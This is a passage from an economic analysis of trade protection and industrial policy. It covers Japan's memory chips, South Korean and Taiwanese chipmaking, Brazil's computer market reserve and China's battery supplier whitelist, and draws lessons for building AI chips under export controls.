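Baldwin and Krugman call their work a preliminary attempt, and they are right to be cautious. The 26% tariff is a residual, so it includes everything that kept American sales in Japan below the model's prediction, whether government pressure, loyalty to familiar suppliers or a lack of effort by American firms. They also had no direct figures for who sold memory chips to whom, so they estimated market shares by assuming that memory followed the same pattern as integrated circuits in general.

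The model's conjectural variations, which describe how each firm expects its rivals to react to changes in its output, are more worrying. Costs in the model fall so steeply with output that only about two firms could break even in a single market if each expected no reaction. About fourteen firms actually made the chip. To explain how so many survived, the model has to assume that firms were very cautious about expanding output, and it also assumes that they would have been just as cautious if Japan had opened its market.

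Baldwin and Krugman suspect that they may have overstated the advantage of size. Yields might have improved partly with time, regardless of a firm's output. Irwin and Klenow later found that chipmakers also learned from each other's production, which also suggests that size mattered less. If so, a Japanese firm that lost sales at home would have fallen less far behind, and some Japanese producers might have survived. I find it believable that the closed market helped Japanese exports, but the claim that the industry would have disappeared completely without it looks exaggerated.

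The welfare result is also sensitive to what the model leaves out. The model assumes that firms broke even, so Japan's chipmakers earn no profits from protection that could offset the higher prices. The calculation stops at the end of the 16K generation and excludes any benefit to other industries. Japan's loss is about 40 units out of 739, so fairly small gains from the 64K and later chips could have cancelled it.

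It is unclear whether the 16K brought such gains. Baldwin and Krugman mention the view that a firm had to make 16K chips to succeed with the 64K, but also note that Intel deliberately skipped a generation to get ahead of its competitors. Irwin and Klenow found that little learning carried over between most DRAM generations, so protection of the 16K may explain less of Japan's lead in the 64K than the order of events suggests.

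### Other reasons for Japan's success

Japanese firms had a sheltered home market in the 1950s and 1960s, yet they still sold the 4K chip only in Japan. Exports grew rapidly after the formal barriers had come down. Protection may have been necessary for that growth, but something else must have changed by the late 1970s.

Licensed technology had narrowed the gap by then. The simulation's result depends on Japanese firms being nearly as good as American ones, with a cost disadvantage of only about 6% at equal output. Another estimate that Baldwin and Krugman cite is 10–15%. A sheltered market can turn a small disadvantage into an export advantage, but it would have done much less for a firm whose costs were three times its rival's.

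Japanese firms also had backers who were willing to wait longer for returns. Most belonged to a *keiretsu*, a group of affiliated companies that included a large bank. They invested more heavily than American firms and, Bown and Wang explain, could keep expanding during downturns, when American firms could not. This is a big advantage in an industry with sharp booms and slumps, because a firm that builds during a slump has capacity ready when demand returns. High Japanese savings helped fund this investment, while high American interest rates and a strong dollar made Japanese goods relatively cheap in the United States.

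Quality also helped Japanese firms sell their chips in the United States. In 1980 the American computer maker Hewlett-Packard reported that the Japanese 16K chips it had tested failed far less often than American ones. American customers would not have bought bad chips just because Japan's home market was closed. Higher sales could have improved quality by giving firms more practice, but Hatch and Mowery's work on learning in chip factories suggests that firms also have to work on quality deliberately.

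The Japanese market was closed mainly to foreigners. Five Japanese firms sold the 16K chip: NEC, Fujitsu, Hitachi, Toshiba and Mitsubishi. Together they made about 36% of world output between 1977 and 1983, and NEC, the largest, made 15%. These firms still had to compete with each other, and exporting exposed them to American rivals as well, so the usual worry that protection removes competition applies less here.

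None of these explanations accounts for why American firms had a 72% share in third countries but only 13% in Japan, because cheap capital and better quality would have helped Japanese firms in Europe too. This gap is the best evidence that Japan's market was closed, though it cannot show that the closure caused the exports. Most likely, the closed market gave extra volume to firms that were already close to competitive and had the money to expand.

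Two of these conditions matter for AI chips. Japanese firms could build enough capacity to meet demand in their home market, so they gained experience as they sold more. Their customers also lost little, because a Japanese memory chip did the same job as an American one. In the simulation, the closed market raised chip prices for Japanese buyers by about 7%. Developers who have to use an AI chip with half the performance of a foreign one lose much more.

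### The 1986 agreement and its price floors

As trade friction grew in the early 1980s, the Japanese government pressed its chipmakers to export less. Flamm (1993) observes that this in effect approved an export cartel, in which sellers jointly hold back supply to raise prices. American chipmakers took the restraint as proof of a plan to drive out rivals with low prices and then charge more. But American pressure had led to the restraint, so Flamm suggests that a sceptic could see the accusation as a self-fulfilling prophecy.

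In 1985 memory prices collapsed, in some cases to a tenth of the previous year's level, and Intel left the DRAM business. The US government threatened tariffs, and in 1986 the two countries signed the US–Japan Semiconductor Agreement. *The U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Trade Conflict* (Irwin, 1996) describes the agreement's two main promises: Japan would stop its firms from "dumping" chips (selling them at unfairly low prices) anywhere in the world, and it would help foreign producers win 20% of the Japanese market within five years.

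The second promise was nearly the opposite of reserved demand, because it set aside part of the home market for foreign firms. When Japan missed the agreement's goals, the US government put tariffs on Japanese goods that contained chips, including computers and televisions. Bown and Wang note that treating an ally so aggressively was unusual, and possible partly because Japan depended on the United States for its defence.

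The first promise put a floor under prices, so American computer makers paid more. Japanese chipmakers kept the extra money on the chips they could still sell, whereas a tariff would have sent it to the US Treasury. According to *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* (1994), prices for some chips rose so steeply that the computer makers and other chip users forced the US government to drop the price provisions in 1991. The provisions also turned out to partly violate international trade rules.

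The agreement did not quickly restore America's lead. Three of the world's ten largest chip companies by revenue were Japanese in 1980, and five were in 1990, when NEC and Toshiba ranked first and second. The US government also copied part of the Japanese approach. From 1988, the Defense Department gave $100 million a year for five years to SEMATECH, a research consortium of 14 American chipmakers. SEMATECH received mixed reviews.

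Higher prices also helped newcomers enter the market at a profit. South Korean firms had begun making DRAM in earnest after 1983, and they were well placed to take customers from Japanese chipmakers.

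## South Korea and Taiwan: catching up by exporting

South Korea's chipmakers lacked the large home market that Japan's could build on. *Korean Semiconductor Industry Analysis* (Tatsuno 1986), a report for the market research firm Dataquest, estimates that buyers in South Korea spent $304 million on chips in 1984, about 1% of the value of world production. Taiwan was at a similar level of development and had half as many people. Yet South Korea reached the frontier in memory chips, and Taiwan reached it in manufacturing chips designed by other companies, so a country can catch up without a large home market reserved for its own firms.

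### A home market smaller than the investment

Tatsuno's estimates show how little reserved demand could have done for South Korean chipmakers.

| Millions of dollars | 1984 | 1985 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips bought in South Korea, from all suppliers | 304 | 255 |
| Chips bought in South Korea from South Korean firms | 47 | 39 |
| Total chip revenue of Samsung, Gold Star and Korea Electronics | 114 | 172 |
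| Chip investment by those three firms and Hyundai | 586 | 528 |

Even if South Korea had banned all foreign chips, its firms would have gained sales worth only about half of what they were investing each year. By these estimates, the three firms with significant sales earned at least three-quarters of their 1985 chip revenue abroad.

The government did offer some protection. Its Fourth Five-Year Plan (1977–81) made semiconductors a strategic industry. Goldberg and colleagues list protection of the home market among the measures, along with an industrial estate for chip and computer makers and a public research institute. But foreign firms still supplied about 85% of the chips bought in South Korea in 1984, so the protection must have left most of the market open. Part of the demand came from factories assembling circuit boards and computers for American companies. South Korea could have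 lost those orders if it had forced the factories to use untested local chips.

The South Korean government reserved the market for telephone switches for domestic firms more firmly than the market for chips. It chose Samsung and Gold Star (now LG) to digitise the telephone systems of the country's cities. The communications ministry used its control over purchasing to persuade Ericsson and other foreign suppliers to share some of their switching technology and train public researchers. Those researchers then designed a switch suited to a country with a large rural population, and private firms manufactured it.

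Credit mattered more than captive customers to South Korea's chipmakers. Samsung, Gold Star and Hyundai borrowed more than 90% of the nearly $1 billion they invested in chips from the beginning of 1983, and the government planned to lend the industry $346 million by 1987. In 1984 Samsung's chip and telecommunications company took in $114 million from switches and $60 million from chips, but its entire net profit that year was $7.3 million, and it spent at least $164 million on chip plants.

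### What the heavy-industry drive achieved

The South Korean state had used cheap credit before, when it promoted steel, other metals, shipbuilding, machinery, electronics and petrochemicals from 1973 to 1979 under President Park Chung-hee. *Manufacturing Revolutions* (Lane, 2025) estimated the effects of this drive. Park began it after the United States said it would no longer give its Asian allies direct military support, because South Korea had no arms industry to rely on. The government dismantled the programme after Park's assassination. The drive is easier to study because it started and ended for political reasons, not in response to how the industries were doing.

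Lane compared the targeted industries with the rest of South Korean manufacturing, before and after the drive began. The more detailed data cover 278 industries from 1970 to 1986. Without its control variables, the main equation is

ln(y_it) = α_i + τ_t + Σ_j β_j (Targeted_i × Year_j) + ε_it

y_it is the output, or another outcome, of industry i in year t. α_i captures lasting differences between industries, τ_t captures whatever affected all industries that year, and ε_it is the remaining error. Each β_j measures how much the gap between targeted and other industries in year j differed from its 1972 level. If the two groups would have grown in parallel without the drive, β_j is the drive's effect. They grew at similar rates before 1973, which supports that assumption but cannot prove it.

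The preferred estimates also adjust for earlier differences in wages, plant size, material costs and productivity. They imply that the drive raised output in the targeted industries by 128% relative to the others. Output per worker rose by 17%, and prices were about 10% lower. Data on 88 broader industries, which go back to 1967, imply a smaller output gain of about 77%. A worldwide boom in heavy industry does not seem to explain the result, because Lane found that South Korea's targeted industries also increased their exports relative to the same industries in other countries. The export gains were strongest in the 1980s, after the drive had ended.

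However, the study offers little support for reserved demand. The drive made factories cheaper to build but did little to force anyone to buy their products. State-directed loans carried interest rates about five percentage points below the benchmark, and targeted firms could import materials and machines with little or no duty. The targeted industries had less protection against competing imports, on average, than the rest.

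Its relevance to chips is also limited. The estimates are averages across six sectors, of which electronics was one, and the drive ended four years before Samsung entered the DRAM business. Much of the extra output came from extra workers, machines and materials. In the 1980s, plants in the targeted industries produced only 0–6% more than other plants from the same inputs. Lane does not add up the costs, so the results cannot show whether the drive passed Bastable's test. The late export gains suggest that a government could easily give up on a policy too soon.

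### Licensed designs and a public laboratory

Samsung's chip business began with a production line from California. SemiWiki recounts that in 1973 a Sunnyvale start-up making chips for digital watches could not keep up with demand. Its backer would pay for expansion only in South Korea, so the company shipped its production line there. Samsung became a partner and later bought the business.

The South Korean government founded a chip research institute in 1976 and merged it with a telecommunications institute in 1985 to form the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI). Before the merger, the chip institute had licensed a manufacturing process and a 32K read-only memory chip from an American firm, VLSI Technology. According to ETRI, its engineers then developed their own improvements and produced a 64K version in only about a month, which suggests they were doing more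 than following instructions.

In 1983 Hyundai went straight into advanced chips, and its rivals Samsung and Gold Star responded with even larger investments. Samsung licensed designs for 64K and 256K DRAM from Micron. It also opened a subsidiary in Santa Clara, where about 150 people developed new chips and fixed faults on a small production line before Samsung mass-produced them in South Korea. Goldberg and colleagues cite a count of 22 technology alliances between the three South Korean groups and foreign firms in 1983–85. South Korea had no major maker of chipmaking equipment, so American firms supplied about 70% of the machines for the new factories and Japanese firms supplied the rest.

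Memory prices collapsed in 1985, leaving the new producers with huge losses. Tatsuno wrote that they had the expertise, the licences and the people "but no market". Hyundai closed its Californian factory. To fill their plants at home, the companies made chips under contract for foreign firms, including Texas Instruments. South Korea's own chip purchases fell by 16% that year, so even reserving the entire domestic market for these companies would have done little to help them.

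The groups could keep going because they were large and could still borrow. Samsung's 256K chip passed IBM's quality tests, according to Asia Business Daily's *The Key Figures Behind Korea's D-RAM Success*. In 1987 a boom in personal computers brought Samsung enough orders to make up its accumulated chip losses. The price floors in the US–Japan agreement also helped. Samsung recovered partly because it had kept its factories open, but the boom and the price floors were not its doing.

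Public research helped the firms with later generations. In 1984 the government announced a joint project, budgeted at about $91 million, with the four largest conglomerates to develop a 1M DRAM. ETRI (2015) largely credits joint research for South Korea's 4M chip and says the country developed it slightly ahead of the leaders. The claim of a lead is hard to reconcile with ETRI's statement elsewhere that the United States and Japan already had 4M prototypes in 1985, and the institute has an obvious interest in a favorable account. South Korea had at least caught up substantially by the time it developed the 4M chip.

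By 1996 South Korean firms made around 40% of the world's DRAM. In the second quarter of 2022, Samsung and SK Hynix, Hyundai's successor, together held 71% of the market, according to Asia Business Daily's *History of D-RAM, the Hero of Korea's Semiconductor Miracle*. Industry experts quoted by Martin in *How Samsung Got Into the Chip Business* mainly attribute Samsung's success to its heavy spending on research. Samsung was also among the first to use larger wafers, which yield more chips per pass through the factory.

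### Taiwan's public pilot plant

Taiwan had no company like Samsung. Its economy consisted mostly of small and medium-sized firms that could not have borrowed hundreds of millions of dollars for a chip factory, so the government built one itself. In the mid-1970s a new public research centre, later called the Electronics Research and Service Organization, set up a pilot plant with technology from the American electronics company RCA. A pilot plant makes chips on a small scale, so engineers can practise running a production line before anyone pays for a full-sized one.

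According to Goldberg and colleagues, the centre later worked on design software and the masks that carry a circuit's pattern, and in the 1980s on more advanced chips. The government then passed the technology to private industry through licences and spin-off companies, including United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC) and TSMC. It also offered private firms cheap loans, tax breaks and low-cost land. As the industry matured, the state withdrew from its leading role.

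Robert Baldwin objected that a tariff gives firms little reason to be the first to learn a new technology. Taiwan avoided this problem by paying for the early learning directly and then spreading the results among private firms.

TSMC's business model also made the size of Taiwan's home market almost irrelevant. A foundry needs customers with good designs, and they can be anywhere because chips are light, valuable and cheap to ship. By pooling their orders, a foundry can fill an expensive factory even if no single customer could. Taiwan now makes about 59% of the wafers that chip companies outsource.

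Those customers may also teach the foundry. They work closely with its engineers to make a design manufacturable, and many place orders with foundries in several countries. Goldberg and colleagues suggest that customers and equipment suppliers carry know-how from one foundry to another, which could explain part of the cross-border learning they measured. This remains a hypothesis, because their data cannot show how the know-how spread. If it is right, a foundry that sells only to domestic customers loses a source of knowledge as well as sales.

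### Export discipline

Economists use the term "export discipline" for the practice of judging protected or subsidised firms by their sales abroad. Officials can judge a firm's products more easily from foreign orders than from sales in a reserved market, because a government cannot force foreign companies to buy bad chips. Officials can also make support depend on exports. South Korea let exporters deduct part of their foreign revenue from taxable income and set aside special reserves for developing overseas markets. Firms that sold only at home would have gained nothing from these rules.

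Juhász, Lane and Rodrik (2023), in *The New Economics of Industrial Policy*, argue that governments do not need to pick winners consistently, as long as they can stop supporting the losers. Exports make losers easier to spot. If domestic buyers have no alternative, even bad chipmakers can sell everything they make, so officials cannot use sales to tell them from good ones.

Exports are still an imperfect test. A firm with cheap government loans can sell abroad below cost, so high export volume may show only that the government is subsidizing the sales. Profits can mislead in the other direction. An official who ended support for every loss-making chip exporter in 1985 would have cut off Samsung two years before it recovered. IBM's quality tests were probably a better guide to Samsung's prospects that year than its accounts were.

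Studies have also not cleanly measured what export discipline contributed. The heavy-industry drive had an export target, but it also provided cheap loans and duty-free inputs, and no similar group of South Korean firms received the same support without pressure to export. Juhász and colleagues warn that lessons from East Asia are hard to apply elsewhere without considering differences in institutions. Writing an export target into a loan will not give a government the ability to refuse a powerful company if it lacks that ability already.

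### Was foreign technology necessary?

South Korea and Taiwan caught up in chipmaking without reserving much demand for domestic producers, but both relied on substantial foreign technology. Goldberg and colleagues found no country outside the United States that had built its chip industry without such technology.

American firms were the main source of technology. As with Japan, US antitrust policy and Cold War alliances helped, but the firms also had commercial motives. AT&T owned 44% of Gold Star's chip company. Intel licensed Samsung to make and sell Intel processors in South Korea. Several deals were second-source agreements, which let another firm make the same chip to reassure customers who do not want to depend on one supplier.

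Japanese firms were more reluctant to share technology because they expected South Korea to become a competitor, as its later share of the DRAM market confirmed. Tatsuno counted more than 200 technology agreements between South Korean and Japanese companies, but very few covered chips. An ally's companies may be unwilling to share technology even when its government is willing.

The finding does not prove that foreign technology is indispensable. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could all buy know-how and had little reason to reinvent it, so their histories don't show what they would have done without it. The three cases are also not independent, because they drew on the same American industry under the same alliance system, and South Korea's planners borrowed parts of an earlier Japanese plan. China had less access and made less progress, but it differed from the others in many other ways.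 The Soviet Union, which made chips under Western export controls, would be a closer test, but Goldberg and colleagues' history does not cover it.

In the history reviewed here, no country caught up quickly while the leading firms and governments were trying to stop it. South Korea's speed is therefore a poor forecast for a country facing such opposition, even if its government spends as much and its engineers are as good.

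The United States was an exception. Its military bought 72% of the integrated circuits produced in 1965, and it required contractors to share what they learned. The guaranteed demand probably helped. But American firms were inventing the product, so the military did not have to give up a better foreign chip to buy theirs.

### What a country under export controls can copy

A government under export controls can still copy the public laboratory, the joint research projects and the cheap credit. It can also spread publicly funded knowledge among several firms, as Taiwan did. Duty-free imports are less useful, since removing a tariff does not help if the supplier's government forbids the sale. South Korea bought nearly all its important chipmaking machines from the United States and Japan, and a country that cannot buy them abroad has to develop much of the equipment industry as well.

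Licences for current designs and a development office in Silicon Valley are also hard to replace. Hiring experienced engineers from abroad may bring in some of the same knowledge, though controls can restrict such hiring too. China has long struggled to find foreign chip companies willing to share their best technology.

A large country has less need to export for volume, because orders from its own AI developers could fill many factories. South Korea could not have done this with domestic buyers in 1984. But a large country would still need a way to judge how good its chips are. Selling to countries outside the control regime would help, and so would letting domestic developers choose freely among several domestic suppliers. Competition among those suppliers can show which domestic chip is best, but not how far it lags behind the foreign chips that buyers are not allowed to choose. Officials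 would therefore have to test domestic and foreign chips side by side and be willing to act on a bad result.

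## Brazilian computers and Chinese batteries: two reserved markets compared

Brazil and China, unlike South Korea in the 1980s, had home markets large enough to be worth reserving. Brazil reserved its small-computer market for Brazilian firms from 1977 until the early 1990s, but those firms never caught up with foreign ones. China tied its electric car subsidies to Chinese batteries from 2016 to 2019. By 2024 it made almost 80% of the world's lithium-ion car batteries, according to American Security Project's *Charging Ahead* (2025). Both countries reserved demand for domestic firms, so that policy alone cannot explain their different results.

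### Brazil's market reserve

Brazil's military government began protecting its "informatics" industry in 1977. Protection started with small computers and spread to many other data-processing devices and their parts (Luzio and Greenstein, 1993, *Measuring the Performance of a Protected Infant Industry*). IBM and Burroughs could still make mainframes in Brazil, but no foreign company could make microcomputers there, and the government all but banned imports. Congress wrote the policy into the Informatics Law of 1984. England, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea also protected their computer industries. According to *The Brazilian Microcomputer Industry* (Luzio, 1994), Brazil's policy stood out for how many products it covered and how strongly it opposed foreign participation.

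Japan's trade ministry had used the country's closed market to bargain for foreign licences. Brazil instead barred protected firms from using foreign technology if a Brazilian version existed, as Tigre and Botelho (1999) explain in *Brazil Meets the Global Challenge*. They add that leading foreign firms were reluctant to license key technology to a market where they could hardly sell. AT&T refused to license its Unix operating system because it thought Brazil protected software rights too weakly, so the Brazilian firm Cobra wrote its own compatible system. A country that closes its market can therefore lose foreign know-how even when no foreign government blocks the transfer.

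Brazilian firms made 614 microcomputers in 1980 and 183,056 in 1986. Langer, in *Generations of Scientists and Engineers*, described Brazil as one of the world's major manufacturers of microcomputers. Most of the machines were copies of American designs, at first various models and later mainly the IBM PC. Ten firms made about 80% of the legal sales, which works out at an average of fewer than 15,000 machines each in 1986, and they exported almost nothing.

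Large companies and public agencies had to buy Brazilian-made computers because inspectors could easily catch them with illegal ones. Individuals mostly bought smuggled computers, which were better but came without official repairs. By one estimate, smugglers supplied 65% of the PC market by 1991. Smuggling also hurt the firms the policy was supposed to help. Seward, who traced the end of the market reserve, found that companies doing serious research often lost out to rivals that smuggled in components or copied foreign technology.

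### How far behind the machines were

Computers improve so quickly that a simple price comparison is misleading. A Brazilian PC of 1988 might cost as much as one from 1985 and do far more. Luzio and Greenstein dealt with this by using a hedonic regression, which estimates how much buyers pay for each feature of a product. They collected 2,461 prices for 513 Brazilian models from lists in the newspaper *Folha de São Paulo*, covering October 1984 to July 1992. In simplified form, their equation is

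ln(price) = constant + Σ β_k × ln(feature k) + γ_t + age effect + error

The features include memory, disk capacity and type of processor. In the results, doubling a machine's memory, with everything else the same, raised its price by about 28%. γ_t captures the price level in quarter t after accounting for these features. The quality-adjusted price in quarter t, as a percentage of its level in quarter s, is 100 × exp(γ_t − γ_s).

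By this measure Brazilian computers improved fast. The inflation-adjusted price of a machine with given features fell by roughly 28% a year between late 1984 and mid-1992, to about a twelfth of its starting level. This shows that a protected industry can make rapid progress, but American firms were also progressing and had started ahead.

To measure the gap, Luzio and Greenstein used an existing study of American prices to estimate what the average Brazilian machine of 1984 would have cost in the United States. Their estimate was 53% of the Brazilian price, which meant Brazilian buyers were paying 87% more. Luzio and Greenstein also compared when buyers in each country could get the same performance for the same money. By this measure, the Brazilian market of 1985 matched the American market of mid-1981, and by 1990 Brazil was more than five years behind.

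The lag in years is more convincing than the price gap, because the price comparison relies on Brazil's official exchange rate, which the government froze for parts of 1986 and 1989. The extra cost of a Brazilian machine falls from 87% in 1984 to 27% in 1988, which is hard to reconcile with a widening lag over most of the same period. Tigre and Botelho cite a 1989 comparison in which microcomputers cost only 15% more in Brazil than in England and France, though this may be an easier standard than American prices. In the published version of the study, Luzio and Greenstein (1995) still put the lag at three to five years and concluded that Brazil had advanced more slowly than its potential foreign competitors.

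### What computer users paid

Luzio and Greenstein then estimated how much Brazilian buyers would have gained from American prices. Their formula is

gain = S × k × (1 + ½ × e × k)

In 1984 buyers spent $127 million on legal Brazilian machines (S), and the price would have fallen by 47% (k = 0.47). Assuming an elasticity of demand (e) of 1.5, buyers would have gained about $80 million. Most of this is money saved on machines they bought anyway, and the rest comes from extra machines they would have bought at the lower price.

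For 1984–88, the 1993 draft put the total at $716 million, or 33% of what buyers spent. The published article lowered the share to nearly 20%. Both figures probably underestimate the loss to users, because they leave out the work that companies could have done with better computers. By the end of the 1980s, exporters such as carmakers that relied on computer-controlled machine tools were complaining that the policy held back their productivity. But neither figure subtracts the extra profits of Brazilian computer makers, so the loss to the whole country was smaller than the loss to users.

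Brazilian computers were expensive partly because the government also protected the industries that made their parts. Content rules made computer firms buy Brazilian transistors, capacitors and picture tubes, which cost two to five times as much as they did abroad. Brazil was trying to build every stage of the supply chain at once, so each protected industry had expensive suppliers. Computer assembly might have had a better chance if the government had let assemblers import parts freely.

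### The end of the policy

Fernando Collor, who became president in 1990, had promised in his campaign to phase out protection by the end of 1992. Buyers put off purchases to wait for imports. Domestic firms cut prices and closed inefficient product lines, and many engineers lost their jobs. Quality-adjusted prices in dollars had been falling by 4.6% a quarter and began falling by 15% a quarter. Exchange-rate swings exaggerate the change, but even in inflation-adjusted Brazilian money, the quarterly decline grew from 6.6% to 9.4%.

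Firms can't have learned to make cheaper computers overnight, so part of the earlier high prices must have been profit or waste. Brazil's lag behind the United States shrank to about four years. After restrictions ended, most Brazilian-owned hardware makers disappeared, moved into services and distribution, or sold themselves to foreign companies.

### What defenders of the policy point to

Tigre and Botelho argue that the reserve left Brazil with valuable skills. Because firms could not easily license foreign technology, they employed tens of thousands of engineers in research and development. Many of these engineers later helped build Brazil's internet businesses. Beck, in *Computer bargaining in Mexico and Brazil 1970-1990*, also credits the Brazilian state with drawing domestic banks and industrial groups into the industry and developing local technological capacity.

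Banking automation is the best example. Brazil's banks had branches across a huge country with very high inflation, so they had strong reasons to process payments quickly. They adopted computers early and supported domestic suppliers, which built systems to suit them. Three of those suppliers, Procomp, SID and Itautec, survived the arrival of foreign competition, and Itautec was still the country's second-largest computer company in the late 1990s. Cassiolato uses the banks in *A conexão entre usuários e produtores de alta tecnologia* to argue that a developing country has its best chance of entering a high-tech industry while the technology is new, and that close contact between users and producers is important to the process.

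This evidence shows that the reserve years produced lasting value, but not that Brazil needed the reserve to get it. The banks would have wanted automation even with imported hardware, and the government could have paid for engineering research directly. The banking suppliers also did best where knowing the customer mattered more than making cheap machines. Luzio and Greenstein's cost estimate leaves out the value of the engineers' skills, so a full accounting would be more favorable to the policy. Even so, it seems unlikely to show that the policy achieved its original aim, a computer industry with its own technology and competitive prices.

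### China's battery whitelist

The Chinese government took a narrower approach. In 2015 it published a list of approved suppliers of electric car batteries. The list eventually had 57 names, according to SMM's *China to open auto battery market to foreign suppliers* (2019), and the leading foreign battery makers were not on it. From January 2016 a car had to use a battery from an approved supplier to qualify for the government's purchase subsidy.

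Carmakers could still legally buy Korean or Japanese batteries, but their cars could hardly compete without the subsidy. Argus Media's *China keeps EV sector shut for Korean battery producers* (2019) reported that it was worth up to 40% of a car's price. The rule protected Chinese companies rather than factories in China. South Korea's SK Innovation stopped production at its Chinese joint-venture plant in early 2017 after failing to get on the list, according to SMM's *What kind of opponents will we face*.

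The share of electric cars sold in China with Chinese batteries rose from below 70% in 2016 to nearly 90% in 2019. The government abolished its list of recommended battery suppliers on 21 June 2019. Foreign makers had complained that the list discouraged competition (Sun, Yang and Goh, 2019, *China scraps list of recommended auto battery suppliers*, Reuters).

### Working out what a battery costs

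Battery makers keep their costs secret, so Barwick, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Drive Down the Cost*, had to infer them. They used sales, prices and battery suppliers for electric car models in 13 countries from 2013 to 2020, covering more than 95% of world sales. They split the price of a car into four parts:

car price = battery cost + other costs + battery maker's markup + carmaker's markup

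The researchers estimated each carmaker's markup from how buyers respond to prices, and the battery markup from a model of bargaining between carmakers and battery makers. Subtracting both markups from the car's price leaves its cost. They then tested how the battery part of that cost changed as each supplier gained experience.

A simple comparison would overstate learning, because firms that are efficient for other reasons also sell more. Barwick and colleagues therefore studied experience that firms gained because of government decisions. A supplier sold more batteries when its customers' cars received larger subsidies, regardless of its efficiency, and the whitelist likewise raised Chinese suppliers' sales.

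Their current estimate is a learning rate of 9.2%. The January 2025 draft gave 7.5%, and a November 2024 seminar notice, EPIC's *Faculty Workshop*, gave 8.6%. The estimate depends a lot on what else the model accounts for. In the January draft, it was 13% before they accounted for general technical progress, larger factories and carmakers' own experience.

Stanford SCCEI's *It's Not Just Subsidies*, a research brief on the study, attributes 42% of the fall in battery costs between 2013 and 2020 to learning, even at a learning rate of 9.2%, because output doubled many times. It attributes another 34% to technical progress across the industry. Much of the learning probably came from wasting less. When Tesla and Panasonic opened their battery factory in Nevada in 2017, they scrapped 80–90% of what it made and took years to get that down to 15%.

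Battery makers seem to have learned mostly from their own production. In the January draft, a firm learned only about 4% as much from a battery made by a domestic rival as from one of its own. That estimate is imprecise, and Barwick and colleagues could not separate learning across borders from general technical progress. Still, the spillover is much weaker than in the chip studies. Kemp's argument for protection, which depends on firms learning from one another, therefore has little support here.

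The study offers another reason for public support. When CATL, China's largest battery maker, was given extra experience in a simulation, it kept only 22% of the resulting gains. The rest went to carmakers and car buyers through lower prices. CATL therefore had too little reason to expand, even though it kept its know-how to itself. A subsidy for electric cars addresses that problem without shutting out foreign batteries.

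### Who gained from the whitelist

Barwick and colleagues simulated the industry with and without the whitelist, keeping China's subsidies the same. The January draft gives these results:

| Group | Effect of the whitelist |
|---|---|
| Chinese battery makers | Profits up by $3.17 billion |
| Chinese car buyers | Worse off by $0.80 billion |
| Chinese electric car makers | Lower profits in 2016–17, higher profits in 2018–20, modest gain overall |
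| Europe, Japan, South Korea, the US and Canada | Worse off by $5.88 billion |

China gained overall, so the policy passes something like Bastable's test within the years studied. The world as a whole lost, because production moved from efficient Japanese and South Korean firms to Chinese firms whose costs were higher at the time. The foreign firms also learned more slowly, which made electric cars more expensive in Europe and the United States. The current version of the study estimates the loss abroad at $7.64 billion.

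Chinese battery makers did catch up. By the January draft's estimates, the leading Chinese suppliers had costs of about $750 per kilowatt-hour of battery capacity in 2014, compared with $650 for South Korean suppliers and $550 for Japanese ones. The Chinese suppliers matched South Korean costs by 2018 and Japanese costs by 2020.

The whitelist seems to have caused only a small part of this catching up. In the simulation, it raised Chinese battery makers' sales by 24% over 2016–20 and lowered foreign makers' sales by 14%. At a learning rate of 7.5%, these changes would reduce Chinese costs relative to foreign ones by only about 4%, while the gap with Japan in 2014 was 36%. This calculation is rough, and CATL probably gained more than the average, but most of the catching up must have come from the growth of China's electric car market, which became the world's largest in 2015. In the January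 draft, Chinese purchase subsidies produced net gains of about $30 billion for China, more than ten times what the whitelist produced after subtracting car buyers' losses from battery makers' gains.

The simulation also leaves out decisions about where to build factories, so it misses losses such as SK Innovation's idle plant and may understate the harm to foreign firms. *Industrial Policies for Multi-Stage Production* (Head, Mayer and colleagues, 2026), a related study of American battery policy, does include such decisions. It finds that local content rules for subsidised cars quadruple the growth in American battery-cell factories, but also raise costs and reverse more than half of the increase in electric car use that unrestricted buyer subsidies would bring.

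### The same rule five years later

Barwick and colleagues also simulated running the whitelist from 2021 to 2024 instead. Chinese battery makers would still have gained, but their extra profits would have been about a tenth as large. Car buyers and carmakers would have lost more than under the original whitelist, and China as a whole would have been worse off.

One reason is that batteries had become cheap. A 7.5% cost reduction saves $52 per kilowatt-hour when batteries cost $700 per kilowatt-hour, but only $15 when they cost $200. Another is that, without the earlier whitelist, Japanese and South Korean firms would have built a larger lead in experience by 2021. Chinese carmakers would then have given up better suppliers in return for less learning.

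The simulation assumes that subsidies and industry structure stayed as they were in 2020, so the exact losses are uncertain. The general result, that protection is worth more while costs are high and the leaders' advantage is still small, is more believable and holds in both versions of the study. Both conditions are more common in young technologies than in mature ones, which partly supports Cassiolato's advice to enter early. But early entry is not enough, since Brazil also entered microcomputers early.

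### Why the results differed

China's battery makers started closer to the leaders. Their costs were 36% above Japan's two years before the whitelist took effect, whereas Brazilian computers were priced 87% above American ones after seven years of protection. The comparison is loose because one figure measures costs and the other prices. Still, the size of the gap matters a lot when learning is slow. If costs fall 7.5% with each doubling of total output, a firm must double its output four more times than its rival to close a 36% gap, and 14 more times to close a threefold gap.

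Both technologies improved quickly: battery costs fell by almost 90% between 2010 and 2020, or roughly 20% a year, and quality-adjusted computer prices fell somewhat faster. The more important difference is where the improvements came from. A Brazilian firm that assembled thousands of IBM clones got better at assembly, but the processor was an Intel design, and each new generation came from the United States. Chinese battery makers produced the cells themselves, which account for 70–80% of the cost of a battery pack, so learning to waste less material made the most expensive part of the pack cheaper.

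Chinese battery makers also had better access to foreign inputs than Brazilian computer makers did. The whitelist restricted who could supply finished batteries but did not force battery makers to use Chinese machines or materials. Brazil's content rules raised the price of parts, and its hostility to foreign firms cut off access to foreign designs. China would have been a closer test of the Brazilian approach if it had also required its battery makers to buy every machine at home.

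The two markets differed more in their customers than in the rivalry among domestic producers. Brazil had plenty of computer makers, though bureaucratic rules limited the entry of new ones. China approved dozens of battery suppliers, but sales became concentrated in CATL and its rival BYD. Concentration probably helped, because a battery maker learned mainly from its own output, and two large firms could build up experience faster than many small ones. Chinese battery makers sold mostly to carmakers that had to win over car buyers, while many of Brazil's legal computers went to public agencies and large companies that had no lawful alternative.

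Chinese battery makers also had to prepare for foreign competition. In 2019, South Korean firms were already expanding their factories in China because they expected fairer treatment once the subsidies expired in 2020. Chinese suppliers lost some of their home market share after the whitelist ended, but they kept growing abroad. The share of electric car models outside China with Chinese batteries rose from almost zero in 2016 to 4% in 2019 and 11% in 2020.

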